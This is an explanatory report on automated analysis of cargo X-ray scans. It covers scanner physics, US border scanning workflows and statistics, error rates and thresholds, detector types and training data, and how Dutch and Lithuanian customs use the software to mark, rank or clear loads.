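# Automated Analysis of Cargo Container Scans: Missed Contraband, False Alarms and Officers' Reliance on the Software

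## How containers are scanned and how the images are read

Customs services use X-ray and gamma-ray machines to look inside freight containers, trucks and rail wagons without opening them. The machine produces a scan image of the closed container or vehicle and its contents, and a customs officer checks the image for anomalies, which are parts that differ from what the officer expects of that vehicle or load. An anomaly may be contraband, meaning goods or people illegally hidden or undeclared, or it may be a repaired floor or a badly stacked pallet. To find out which, officers have to inspect the container or vehicle physically by opening, unloading or dismantling it.

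Physical inspection is slow and expensive. Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* that officers must document it well enough for use as evidence, and work carefully enough to avoid compensation claims if the load turns out to be innocent. Scanning lets customs services reserve physical inspection for loads that look suspicious. Increasingly, they also run machine-learning software over the images. The software learns from large sets of example images, then flags new ones by marking or scoring them as deserving attention. Judging how good those flags are requires knowing what a scan image records and what happens to a truck after someone has looked at its image.

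### What a scan image records

Most cargo scanners work by transmission. A source on one side sends X-rays through the vehicle and a row of detectors on the other side measures what gets through. Along the way the load absorbs some of the X-rays and scatters others out of the path. Each pixel therefore records what is left of the beam after everything on one straight line through the container has weakened it. The Beer–Lambert law gives the amount:

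I = I₀ · exp(−Σ μᵢxᵢ)

Here I₀ is the intensity of the unobstructed beam and I is the intensity that reaches the detector. For each material in the beam's path, xᵢ is its thickness and μᵢ is its attenuation coefficient, a measure of how strongly each centimetre weakens the beam. Σ adds up the contributions of all the materials. Lalor and Danagoulian (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Dual Energy X-ray Scanners for Cargo Content Atomic Number*, call the ratio of I to I₀ the transparency. They use a fuller version of the formula, because a real beam contains a range of energies and μ varies with energy. Even that version leaves out scattered X-rays that reach a detector, but the simple form still explains most of what an officer sees.

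It also explains why cargo scanners need high-energy beams. *X-Radiography of Cargo Containers* (Katz, Blanpied and colleagues, 2007) works through the case of a standard 40-foot container, 2.6 metres wide and high, with a typical load of 24 tonnes. Spread evenly, that load puts 78 grams of material in front of every square centimetre of the beam. For X-rays below a few hundred kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of photon energy), the exponent in the formula is 15.6, so only about 1.7 parts in 10 million of the beam get through, too little to form a picture. At several megaelectronvolts (1 MeV is 1,000 keV), the exponent falls to about 2, and 14 percent gets through. *Material Decomposed Cargo Imaging with Dual Energy Megavoltage Radiography* accordingly tested beams at accelerating voltages of 3.5, 6 and 9 megavolts, which set the maximum energy of the X-rays.

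Objects overlap in a single flat picture. The formula contains only a sum, so a pixel shows the total weakening along its line, but not how many objects produced it or in what order they stood. Suppose a stretch of ordinary cargo has an exponent of 2.0 and lets through 13.5 percent of the beam. An extra object with an exponent of 0.1 lowers that to 12.2 percent, and so would 5 percent more of the ordinary cargo. The officer can tell the two apart only by shape, edges and comparison with the surroundings. Some scanners take pictures from two or more directions, which helps. According to Rogers and colleagues, full three-dimensional scanning of the kind used in hospitals is hard to do efficiently at this size. They compare the 67.6 cubic metres of a 40-foot container with the 0.063 cubic metres of a cabin bag. The container is about a thousand times larger, so a handgun that fills much of a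 baggage image takes up a very small part of a cargo image.

Viewing software lets officers adjust what they see. One view shows the negative logarithm of the transparency, which makes each pixel's brightness proportional to thickness and attenuation, but thin items sometimes disappear in it. Scanners record most cargo images in 16 bits, or 65,536 shades, while a typical greyscale display shows 256. One experiment that Rogers and colleagues review found that false colour, a possible way around this limit, gave people no advantage over greyscale in spotting narcotics, weapons and explosives in cargo. In 2016 they considered it unsettled which view was best for people or for algorithms.

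In backscatter imaging, the receiver sits on the same side as the source and collects X-rays that the load reflects. According to *Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), transmission images show steel and other dense objects clearly but may show drugs or explosives only faintly. Backscatter shows light organic materials such as these clearly but cannot penetrate anything thick or dense. Many scanners produce both images because a truck usually contains both kinds of material.

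For transmission systems the usual yardstick of power is the depth of steel the beam can penetrate. The audit gives these values, which come from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects traffic at American ports and land crossings:

| Type of system | Steel penetration |
|---|---|
| Low-energy X-ray | 4 inches (10 cm) |
| Medium-energy X-ray | 6 inches (15 cm) |
| High-energy X-ray | 11–13 inches (28–33 cm) |
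| Gamma-ray | 4–6 inches (10–15 cm) |

Low-energy systems give better images of thin and light objects than high-energy systems do, and people can stay in the vehicle during the scan. A high-energy scan generally requires them to get out and wait elsewhere. CBP's newer drive-through truck scanners, called multi-energy portals, let the driver stay at the wheel by scanning the cab at low energy and the trailer at varying energies. The agency said the portals can scan 50 trucks an hour, compared with seven for older equipment, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, an undated trade-press report.

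### One truck, from declaration to unloading

CBP starts assessing a loaded truck before it reaches a crossing on the US–Mexican border. Staff use the manifest (the list of declared cargo), past inspections and law-enforcement intelligence to pick out high-risk shipments. Sabatino (2026), the acting head of CBP's Office of Field Operations, told a congressional subcommittee that the agency's Automated Targeting System supports this selection.

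At the crossing, the truck may pass through a scanning portal before it reaches the inspection booth. CBP began using large scanners in 1996, but for more than two decades it kept most of them in the secondary inspection area behind the booth, where they scanned only vehicles that an officer had already selected. Since 2020 it has also been placing scanners ahead of the booth. Benedict (2026) explains in *Border Security* that these scan every vehicle except those whose drivers choose an opt-out lane.

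The scan image goes to a command centre, where an officer looks for anomalies and sends a decision to a colleague in the booth. The colleague interviews the driver and checks the documents whatever the image showed, then either admits the truck or refers it. A referral is the decision to send a vehicle or container for further inspection. An anomaly in the image is one reason for a referral, and a doubtful answer from the driver or an alert in the database may be another.

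In secondary inspection, officers may scan the truck again with a large system. If they see an anomaly, they try to locate it with dogs, handheld density meters that detect changes inside door panels or tyres, handheld X-ray devices, and fibrescopes and videoscopes that reach into fuel tanks and dashboards. They usually wait until after these checks to unload cargo, dismantle parts of the vehicle or drill into it. If they find an unknown substance, they can use a handheld chemical analyser to get a first indication of what it is.

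GAO describes a case in which the process worked as intended. At Calexico, California, an officer was reading images from a lane for pre-approved "trusted" travellers, whose status would have been a reason to expect no contraband. The officer noticed anomalies in a passenger vehicle and told the officer in the booth, who referred it for a search. The search found about 200 pounds (90 kg) of methamphetamine.

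Rail and sea cargo go through a similar process, but the logistics differ. Trains roll slowly through a scanner, and if the scan shows an anomaly, officers stop the train or have the wagon separated at a rail yard. For sea containers, Rogers and colleagues describe a sequence of selection, scanning and physical inspection, in which customs services often add a small random sample to the containers they select on grounds of risk. The random sample matters because other loads are opened only if the paperwork, image or interview gives someone a reason to refer them, so nobody learns whether it was right to let the unopened ones pass.

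### Where software can enter

Software can be used at several points in this chain, and it affects the officer's job differently at each. Before the scan, it can score shipments on their documents and history. After the scan, Rogers and colleagues distinguish two uses of image analysis. In "assisted inspection", the software draws a box around a suspicious region, perhaps with a confidence score, and the officer then searches the marked image. In "assisted selection", the software analyses images of all passing cargo, and its results help determine which loads a person will examine. Assisted selection only makes sense where scanners are fast enough to image everything, such as rail scanners that can handle trains at up to 60 km/h.

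An officer who receives a marked image can still notice something outside the marked area, but one who receives only the flagged images has no chance to spot anything in the others. Under automatic clearing, a customs service releases unflagged loads without any officer reading their images. Software can also check whether the load in an image matches its description in the manifest. CBP, which awarded contracts for anomaly-detection algorithms in 2023, also wants to link its scanners to cargo manifests.

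### How much traffic goes through the scanners

CBP officers scanned over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles with large-scale systems in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to Sabatino. That is an average of about 47,000 scans to read each day. The total covers land crossings as well as seaports, and family cars as well as 40-foot containers, so it doesn't show how many containers CBP scanned. Sabatino credited the scans with intercepting 110,000 pounds (50 tonnes) of narcotics, about $2.2 million in undeclared currency and 66 hidden passengers.

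Seventeen million is a small part of the traffic. In fiscal 2024 alone, 98.4 million passenger vehicles, 13.0 million commercial vehicles and 3.6 million rail containers entered the United States by land. GAO reports the following shares for the southwest border, where CBP has concentrated its new portals:

| Period | Passenger vehicles scanned | Commercial vehicles scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 2% | 16% |
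| Fiscal 2024 | 8% | 27% |
| As of February 2025 | about 9% | 32% |

Rail is the exception, with scanners covering 99 percent of inbound rail cargo. In January 2026, CBP aimed to scan 40 percent of passenger vehicles and 70 percent of commercial vehicles at this border by the end of that September. Congress had asked in 2021 for a plan to reach 100 percent scanning at all land crossings by 2027. Progress has been slow, partly because CBP lacks staff to read the images, and Senator Maggie Hassan pressed the agency about the delays in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hassan Presses CBP Commissioner on Delays in NII Technology Deployment*.

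Scans ahead of the booth also led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 of commercial vehicles in fiscal 2024.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any decision about a scanned load, whether an officer or a piece of software makes it, ends in one of four ways.

| | Load carries contraband | Load carries none |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged or referred | Hit | False alarm |
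| Let pass | Miss | Correct clearance |

Researchers must always say whose decision the table describes. If the software flags a load of hidden cigarettes and the officer dismisses the flag, the software's decision counts as a hit and the officer's as a miss. The software can also raise a false alarm by flagging a real but legal anomaly, such as a spare part in an odd place.

The four cells give several rates with different denominators. The miss rate is the share of loads with contraband that get through, or misses divided by the sum of hits and misses. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent loads that are flagged or referred, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct clearances. Prevalence is the share of all scanned loads that carry contraband. Yield, which statisticians call positive predictive value, is the share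 of flagged or referred loads that carry contraband, or hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms.

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with yield, the share of flags that are correct. A false-alarm rate of 10 percent means that the software flags one innocent load in ten, not that nine flags in ten are correct. When nearly all loads are innocent, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. For the American portals, the figures are some 43,000 referrals in fiscal 2024 and 82 seizures listed by GAO between May 2024 and May 2025. That is very roughly one seizure for every 500 referrals, since the two periods only partly overlap.

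The software usually gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold, which the customs service or the supplier can change. In an example with invented numbers, the software scores images of 1,000 loads from 0 to 1, and 100 of the loads contain contraband. That share is far higher than any border crossing is likely to have, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Threshold | Contraband loads flagged (of 100) | Innocent loads flagged (of 900) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Yield |
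|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 20% | 10% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 270 | 5% | 30% | 26% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 15 more loads of contraband and flags 180 more innocent ones, or 12 additional false alarms for each additional hit. This reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, without changing how well the software tells the two groups apart. To reduce both, the customs service would need clearer images, better software or more information about the load. The choice of row depends on how much harm a missed load does and how many loads the port can unload. A port that can inspect only 60 of these 1,000 loads would have to choose a threshold close to the one in the top row, even if it considered a 50 percent miss rate too high.

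Officers also have thresholds, though nobody sets them as numbers. An officer who refers a truck on a slight suspicion will miss less than an equally skilled officer who waits for a clear shape, but will also send more innocent drivers to the unloading bay. The miss rate of a person or a program therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

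## What the software looks for

People often use "anomaly detection" for two different kinds of program. One may give a high score because part of a scan image resembles a car, and the other only because the load is unlike the loads in earlier images. An officer has to follow up the two results differently, and each program misses contraband that the other might catch.

### Four targets

Some software looks for known objects or materials, such as cars, weapons or cigarettes. Its developers list these in advance, so each flag is labelled with a suspected item. Other software looks for any departure from normal loads. It flags regions that differ from the cargo in its training images, but does not identify what they contain. Software can also check the vehicle or container itself for structural changes, such as a false wall or an altered refrigeration unit. Or it can compare the image with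 the declaration and flag a mismatch, such as drums in a load declared as furniture.

None of these findings proves that a load is contraband. Sterchi and Visser (2017) point out in *Assisted Target Recognition for X-ray Cargo Scanning* that the law forbids some goods altogether, such as cocaine, but that many others need a permit and are illegal only if the waybill (the transport document that lists the goods) does not declare them properly. A program can therefore correctly find a car without establishing whether it is being shipped legally.

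Awkward loads show how the types of software differ. The table below assumes each type does its own job perfectly, so a missing flag reflects the choice of target, not poor performance.

| Load | Known object | Departure from normal loads | Change to the structure | Mismatch with declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car in a container declared as furniture | Flag | No flag if cars are common in the traffic | No flag | Flag |
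| A fairground carousel, legal and correctly declared | No flag | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| A repaired wall panel on a truck with an ordinary load | No flag | Possible flag | Flag | No flag |
| Contraband with the shape and density of the goods around it | No flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |

Flagging the carousel is correct for software that looks for departures from the norm, since few containers hold one, but for the customs service it is a false alarm. The repaired panel is also a real change, and somebody has to examine it or the repair papers to learn that it is innocent. More training does not solve this problem, because if developers added enough repaired panels to the training images for repairs to count as normal, the software would also accept alterations that look like repairs.

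None of the four kinds of software flags contraband that looks exactly like its surroundings, because they all work from the same scan image. In practice the match is rarely perfect, and a slight difference in texture or weight may reveal the contraband. When the image shows no difference, customs services depend on dogs, intelligence or random physical inspection.

ACXIS (Automated Comparison of X-ray Images for Cargo Scanning), a research project that the European Union funded from 2013 to 2017, worked on most of these functions. Dutch and Swiss customs took part, along with research institutes in Switzerland, France and Germany and the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection. *ACXIS*, a poster from the Swiss institute, Empa, lists texture recognition for cigarettes, shape recognition for weapons, a search for discrepancies within a chosen region for narcotics, and an estimate of the load's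 weight. Sterchi and Visser describe one more function, which looked for anomalies in the container's structure. It could flag any kind of goods hidden there, but it did not cover the freight. The functions for cigarettes, weapons and narcotics did cover the freight, but each flagged only its own class of goods.

### Known objects: scoring the image patch by patch

A group at University College London (UCL), which worked on cargo images from 2014 to 2017, introduced deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to their analysis. Later research still relies on that group's work. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) lists 16 datasets for deep learning on security X-rays, of which 15 contain baggage scans and only UCL's contains cargo scans.

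*Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using deep learning* (Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector for cars. The same four researchers describe a detector for much smaller targets in *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016). They call these targets "small metallic threats", a deliberately vague term for objects similar in form to hand drills. Both detectors use a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters (here 3 by 3 pixels) across an image and records where each filter's pattern occurs. Further layers do the same with the output of the layers before them, combining patterns of edges into patterns of shapes. Training adjusts the filters until the final output separates images with the object from images without it.

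For small metallic threats, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It removes black columns left by faulty detectors, evens out the brightness with the help of areas where the beam crossed only air, and replaces isolated wrong pixels.
2. It takes the logarithm of the image.
3. It moves a window of 256 by 256 pixels across the image in steps of 64 pixels, so that neighbouring windows overlap by three quarters.
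4. The network gives each window a score for how likely it is to contain the object or part of it.
5. The highest window score becomes the score of the whole container.
6. If that score exceeds the threshold, the software flags the container.

X-rays weaken exponentially as they pass through material, so the same object takes less off the beam when there is more cargo in the way. The extra object in the earlier Beer–Lambert example, with an exponent of 0.1, took only 1.3 percentage points off the beam behind ordinary cargo, but would take off 9.5 in an otherwise empty container. After the logarithm, the object contributes 0.1 in both cases, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate appearance for every thickness of cargo. This step sharply reduced false alarms in the UCL tests.

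Taking the highest window score suits a small object in a large container. The image of a 40-foot container, at about 2,570 by 850 pixels, yields roughly 370 windows, and averaging their scores would hide the one window that contains a weapon. The drawback is that every innocent window can trigger a false alarm. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the software would flag 31 percent of innocent containers. The true figure would be lower because overlapping windows tend to produce errors together. Even so, a detector that seems accurate on single patches can perform poorly on whole containers, and some recent studies report results only for patches.

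The software also averages the window scores at each point of the image to produce a heat map, which shows officers roughly which part of the load caused the flag.

This method needs labelled images of cargo with and without the object. For cars, the researchers had only 79 images, showing 192 cars, so they oversampled them in training. The images without cars included vans, motorbikes, tractors and bulldozers, so the network learned to give those vehicles low scores. The detector therefore cannot flag a stolen motorbike, even one that is plainly visible in the scan. The software likewise cannot flag any other object for which developers have not trained a detector.

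### Threat image projection as a source of training data

Seizures supply few training images. When Dutch customs began building its own models after ACXIS, it did not produce enough images of cargo that also showed a threat, according to its *Automated detection* (2022). Staging smuggling attempts and scanning them is slow and expensive, so researchers create examples by threat image projection, which inserts an image of a prohibited object into a scan of legitimate cargo. Security services first used the technique to train and test baggage screeners.

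Projection works because X-ray transmission is multiplicative. If cargo lets through a fraction of the beam and an object in front of it lets through another fraction, the two together let through the product:

I(cargo with object) = I(cargo) × T(object)

Here T is the object's own transparency. The rule follows from the Beer–Lambert law, since adding exponents multiplies transparencies.

To obtain T, the UCL researchers scanned real objects, cropped each one out of its image and traced its outline by hand. They divided the cropped picture by the average brightness outside the outline, which removed the background and left only the object's effect on the beam. They could then multiply any cargo image by the result, after flipping the object or slightly changing its intensity for variety. They made 50,000 threat images from about 700 pictures of small metallic threats. They set aside a quarter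 of the data for testing and made sure no cargo background or object picture appeared in both training and testing.

Rogers and colleagues describe work in which researchers added objects to real cargo images without needing a physical object to scan. The researchers simulated the passage of radiation through a three-dimensional computer model and multiplied the result into the images. Rogers and colleagues recommend this method for new threats that have not yet been scanned, such as 3D-printed weapons.

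A detector trained on these synthetic images could learn to recognise traces of the insertion instead of the object, because the multiplication leaves out scattered radiation and an inserted object may have the wrong magnification or too little noise for its surroundings. The detector would then do well on test images made in the same way and badly on real seizures. Jaccard and colleagues cite an earlier study as showing that their synthetic images were indistinguishable from real ones. This answers part of the concern, but not whether randomly placed objects resemble real smuggling, where people choose the position. Projection also uses only the objects in the library, so combining images of 50,000 containers with 700 object pictures gives great variety of cargo but much less variety of threats.

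### Departures from normal loads

Software that looks for departures from normal cargo trains on many images of innocent cargo and needs none of contraband. Andrews and colleagues at UCL developed an early version for empty containers. They shrank each image to 32 by 9 pixels and passed it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from it. The lists for empty containers lay close together. A second algorithm learned the boundary of the region they occupied, and the software treated any image whose list fell outside it as an anomaly. Jaccard and colleagues summarise the method in their paper on cars.

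Loaded containers vary much more in appearance than empty ones. Chandran (2026) notes in *Non-Intrusive Multimodal AI Framework for Detecting Hazardous Misdeclared Cargo in Maritime Containers*, an unreviewed preprint, that legitimate trade includes almost every shape, density and way of packing. Developers can define what is normal for a single trade route or type of goods, or have the software examine patches of the scan, which vary less than whole containers.

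Alotaibi and Nasrabadi (2026), in *Enhancing GANomaly-Based Anomaly Detection for X-Ray Cargo Inspection*, applied a widely used model called GANomaly to patches of 256 by 256 pixels. An encoder compresses the patch x into a list of 512 numbers, zᵢ. Since the patch has 65,536 pixels, this is a reduction of 128 to 1, and it can succeed only by exploiting regularities in the cargo. A decoder rebuilds the patch from the list. A second encoder then compresses the rebuilt patch into another list, zₒ. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the two lists:

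A(x) = ‖zᵢ − zₒ‖²

The network is trained to rebuild patches accurately, to keep the two lists similar, and to produce patches that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. Because all 40,000 training patches showed normal cargo, the network tends to distort unfamiliar objects when it rebuilds them, which makes the two lists differ more.

The original model measures how accurately a patch has been rebuilt by comparing pixels. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi's contribution was to compare features instead, which are the patterns that a network trained on everyday photographs detects in the original and rebuilt patches. Features of medium complexity worked best and fine textures worst, because textures vary a great deal even in normal cargo. The gain was modest. The best version still flagged more than a third of normal patches, and the researchers trained each version only once.

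In principle, this method cannot flag an object that the network rebuilds well. Such objects include contraband built like ordinary cargo, and may include foreign objects with familiar edges and surfaces. The method also depends on examples of anomalies more than its description suggests. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi set the threshold where the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by the widest margin. They calculated this on their test data, and the calculation requires labelled anomalies. A customs service without such examples would have to choose its threshold another way, for instance by the number of flags its officers can handle.

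Real anomalies are scarce even in research. The patches came from CargoX, a dataset that Viriyasaranon, Chae and Choi built for *MFA-net*, a detector of known objects. The dataset's anomalies are synthetic, according to McEldowney, whose thesis at West Virginia University tries a different measure of distance on the same images. In the thesis, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of "teacher" networks on normal cargo. The student has not been trained on unfamiliar cargo, so the places where its output differs from the teachers' mark a possible anomaly.

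Training images treated as normal are only assumed to be free of contraband. Most come from ordinary traffic, and customs services never open most of those containers. If a smuggling method is common enough to appear repeatedly in the images, the network learns it as normal.

Bipin Gaikwad and colleagues at Tufts University combine the search for departures with threat image projection. Their paper appeared in 2025 in the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, and an article by the telecoms company Orange describes the work. The researchers started with images of uniform goods such as tyres or wine bottles and projected artificial three-dimensional shapes into them, first simple cylinders and throwing stars, then shapes resembling coin purses, animal tusks and jugs. They knew where they had inserted each shape, so nobody had to label the images. The model learned to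 separate cargo with an inserted shape from cargo without one, using residual images, which show what remains after the expected cargo is removed.

UCL had projected pictures of real threats so that a network would learn to recognize them. The Tufts shapes are stand-ins meant to teach the network what it looks like when something does not belong. Orange reports that the model located kinds of anomaly absent from its training, and gives an accuracy of 98 percent on several real and synthetic datasets. That is encouraging for detecting new kinds of contraband, but the examples are compact objects among goods of one kind. They give little indication of how the model would handle a mixed load of household effects, which has no regular pattern to disturb.

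*From Simulation to Real Scans* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, applies reconstruction to real cargo scans made with muons instead of X-rays. Muons are particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The software reconstructs a map of how strongly the cargo scatters them and marks the region where the reconstruction differs from the original map.

### Changes to the vehicle itself

A vehicle's structure is more predictable than its load because manufacturers build many copies of the same design, so software can compare a new image with a reference. ACXIS's *X-ray Vision* (2016) describes a tool that does this to find irregularities in general. The tool aligns the two images, a step called registration, then subtracts one from the other and marks the areas that still differ. The officer examines those areas in detail.

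By the Beer–Lambert law, each pixel in a logarithmic image is the sum of what the structure and the load contribute. Subtracting one image from the other cancels the structure if it is the same in both, and leaves any part that someone has added or removed, along with the entire difference between the two loads. The comparison should therefore work best for empty vehicles and for parts that the cargo does not overlap in the picture, such as the cab, the chassis or a refrigeration unit. Behind a mixed load, a changed wall can produce the same difference as a differently packed pallet.

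The training material in this case is a library of reference images, with at least one for each type of vehicle or container, and preferably several so that the software can learn which differences are routine. The images have to come from comparable scanners. According to ACXIS, people adapt easily to the differences in distortion, contrast and noise between machines, but algorithms do not. The project therefore developed a conversion that makes an image from one scanner model look like one from another. Standard container dimensions helped with the geometry, but trucks have no such standard, and owners modify and repair them.

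Comparing a scan with a reference flags contraband in the freight only by accident. It also misses an alteration that the reference vehicle already had, which is a risk when the reference is an earlier scan of the same truck and nobody inspected the truck at the time.

### The image against the declaration

To check a declaration, software needs to know what correctly declared goods look like. Customs services classify goods by tariff codes, and the codes can serve as ready-made labels for scan images. Jaccard and colleagues summarise an early method by Tuszynski and colleagues, who worked with 92 categories of the Harmonized System, the international classification behind most tariffs. For each image, their software counted how many pixels fell into each range of brightness after taking the logarithm. It compared the result with images of other containers declared under the same code by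 adding up the differences:

d = Σ |hₖ − rₖ|

Here hₖ is the share of pixels in brightness range k in the new image, and rₖ is the corresponding share in an earlier image. A large d means that the container does not look like others with the same declaration.

This measure ignores where the pixels are in the image, so it tolerates different ways of stacking the same goods. It can detect a container full of the wrong goods, but it is unlikely to detect something small, such as a weapon hidden among the right goods. A small metallic threat typically covers 0.1 percent of a cargo image, and moving that share of the pixels into other brightness ranges changes d by at most 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 2. Even whole loads are difficult to identify. When the software had to name the category itself, it chose the correct one for 31 percent of containers.

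Neural networks have since replaced such counts. In *On the application of deep learning methods in the real world*, a master's thesis written with Dutch customs, Krebbers trained networks to recognise 14 common classes of goods, including bananas, watermelons and tyres, from patches of real container scans. He reports excellent results. The full customs nomenclature is far larger, with five levels of up to 100 options each, or up to 10 billion possible codes. Many of its distinctions concern material or purpose and may not be visible in a scan.

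Krebbers also found that a network trained on everyday photographs performed well after he retrained only its last layer. The UCL group had found that such networks were worse than older methods at detecting small metallic threats. The results probably differ because the targets differ in size. A container full of bananas shows the same texture across the whole image, which general-purpose filters can detect, but finding a small object in clutter requires filters made for X-rays. If so, a customs service can build a goods classifier with less data than it would need for a weapons detector.

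ACXIS produced a tool that estimates the weight of a load from the image, for comparison with the declared weight. Its description omits the calculation, but a simple version is possible. In the example from Katz and colleagues, 78 grams of cargo per square centimetre gave an exponent of about 2 for high-energy X-rays, or roughly 39 grams per square centimetre for each unit of the exponent. Software could use this ratio to convert each pixel's exponent to grams per square centimetre, multiply by the area the pixel represents and add up the results. Materials differ somewhat in how strongly they weaken the beam, and where no X-rays get through, the result is only a minimum. An estimate accurate to 1 percent would still leave an uncertainty of 240 kilograms on a 24-tonne load.

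Chandran's preprint proposes a single model that learns from images and documents together to detect undeclared dangerous goods, which cause ship fires. The design would also suit contraband. One network turns patches of the scan image into lists of numbers. A language model does the same for the bill of lading, the manifest and the booking description, after the software has corrected spelling variants and picked out chemical names, packing terms and other clues. A fusion layer then combines the two sets of numbers using cross-attention, which computes how relevant each word in the documents is to each image patch, and vice versa. The model can thus compare a patch that looks like dense drums with the word "textiles". It would output a risk score, the probable class of hazard and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and would send uncertain cases to a person. It would also show which image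 region and phrase led to the score.

So far this is a design with an evaluation plan and no results. Training it would require a customs service or port to have kept containers' images, documents and inspection outcomes together, and Chandran expects such outcomes to be rare and late. Documents may also be missing or deliberately vague. A declaration of "general merchandise" excludes almost nothing, so almost no image can contradict it. Comparing the image with the documents would also miss contraband that is too small to change the look of a correctly declared load or that looks like the declared goods. Many mismatches are clerical errors, so a correct flag may lead only to an amended form.

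### What Dutch customs has built and what it still needs

Dutch customs credits the ACXIS project with the first machine-learning model that could detect threats and anomalies in large sea containers. The project also produced a database of over 35,000 samples, according to CASRA (2016), a Swiss project partner that trains X-ray screeners. For some samples, researchers packed real threat items or substitutes among common goods and scanned them. The partners stopped working together after 2017, and each kept only the component it had built. The Dutch administration started again with its own image collection and data science unit, and laboratory staff described the contents of each image by hand.

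*Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023), a set of slides for a workshop with American officials, describes algorithms that Dutch Customs had trained for containers to recognise the 300 most common goods, detect a rarely occurring threat material, and find an anomaly associated with drugs in refrigerated containers. For post and parcels, Dutch Customs had models for pills and for six items that senders often undervalue. These algorithms ran in test environments, and semi-operational trials were due that autumn. The administration wanted to check images against declarations, but could not yet process the two kinds of data together in daily operation. It also wanted one user interface in which officers could choose between fully automated, partly automated and human reading of images.

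The slides summarize the administration's experience as "When it's visible in the image, it can be trained into an algorithm", provided there is enough well-annotated image data. Visibility depends on physics and limits detection of all four targets. If an object changes the beam by less than the noise in the image, the algorithm cannot learn to detect it, even with more examples.

Scans can be annotated only if somebody knows what was in the container. For known objects, that knowledge comes from seizures, mock-ups or projection. For tariff codes, the labels come from declarations, so they include any false declarations that went unnoticed. Software that looks for departures needs the least annotation for training, but its developers still need confirmed cases to test whether it works. Dutch customs emphasised seizures in its list of images that it would like other countries to share. Since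 November 2022 it has been working on image sharing with the American, Australian, Belgian, British, Canadian and New Zealand administrations. One question they have to settle is how secret each of them considers an annotated scan image to be.

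## What customs services use the software for

The same detector can serve different purposes depending on which images officers still read after it has run. Customs services tend to stress that a person makes the final decision, but that doesn't necessarily mean a person looks at every image.

### Marking, ranking and automatic clearing

Customs services can use the software in three ways. In marking, officers read every image, and the software draws boxes around suspicious regions. In ranking, the software sorts the images by score, and officers start with the highest. In automatic clearing, officers read only the images the software flags.

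| Job | Images that officers read | What the score decides | Contraband that the software misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | All | Where the boxes appear | An officer may still notice it |
| Ranking | All, if time allows | The order of reading, and often the time per image | An officer may notice it after getting that far down the list |
| Automatic clearing | Flagged images only | Whether anyone reads the image | No officer sees the image |

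In the earlier invented example of 1,000 loads, the software flagged 80 of the 100 loads with contraband and 90 of the 900 innocent ones at a threshold of 0.5. Under marking, officers would read all 1,000 images and might find some of the 20 loads of contraband that the software missed. Under automatic clearing, they would read only the 170 flagged images, 83 percent fewer, and would not see any of those 20. Under ranking, the result depends on how far down the list they get.

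An unread image does not rule out a referral on other grounds, such as the driver's answers.

### How ranking turns into clearing

Ranking formally keeps even the lowest-scoring load on the list, but customs staff have limited time to review the images because trains and trucks have to move on. In Lithuania, they have up to 30 minutes to analyse the images of a whole train, which can have around 60 wagons, so they have an average of about 30 seconds per wagon.

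If a careful reading takes two minutes, one person can read the scans of 15 wagons before the train leaves, and the other 45 go unread. Ranking then has the same effect on those 45 as automatic clearing, although nobody decided to clear them. The reader could instead study ten wagons carefully and spend only twelve seconds on each of the remaining 50, and every image would still count as read.

Automatic clearing uses a fixed threshold, which a customs service can test and adjust. When officers work down a ranked list until time runs out, the cut-off depends on the other loads on the list. Suppose an officer has time to read fifteen wagons per train. A wagon with a score of 40 percent would get a careful reading if the fifteenth-highest score on the train were 20 percent, but would go unread if that score were 60 percent. A second reader would double the number of wagons read and lower the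 cut-off in both cases. Staffing therefore helps determine how much contraband gets through.

### Lithuania: ranking wagons and trucks

The Lithuanian system, DIRVA, does both marking and ranking. The WTO's *Smarter Screening*, a case study published by the World Trade Organization, describes how it works. When a truck or wagon passes through a scanner at a border post, DIRVA opens a case and goes through these steps:

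1. It checks the quality of the image and, if the image is unusable, gives a reason for scanning again.
2. It identifies the type of vehicle, distinguishing nine categories of railway wagon and road vehicle, and selects an algorithm suited to that type.
3. It reads the vehicle or wagon number from the images, comparing both sides of a wagon where it can, and finds the matching customs declaration.
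4. It looks for anomalies, gives the load a risk score as a percentage, and draws a box around any possible undeclared item.
5. It ranks the vehicles or wagons by risk.

Lithuanian customs has staff at its headquarters, whom it calls analysts, who monitor and read the scans from all the border posts. They decide whether to repeat a scan and whether to send a vehicle or wagon for physical inspection.

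Much of this work involves no judgement about the load. Analysts used to match wagons to declarations by hand, comparing wagon numbers, documents and scanning dates across systems that identified wagons in different ways. A mistake could send officers to the wrong wagon while the suspicious one went through. If the software does the matching reliably, analysts can spend more of the 30 minutes reading images, and are less likely to clear wagons on the software's ranking alone. But the WTO lists having to review every image as a limitation of the old process, so DIRVA is presumably meant to let analysts skip some images, or at least spend less time on them.

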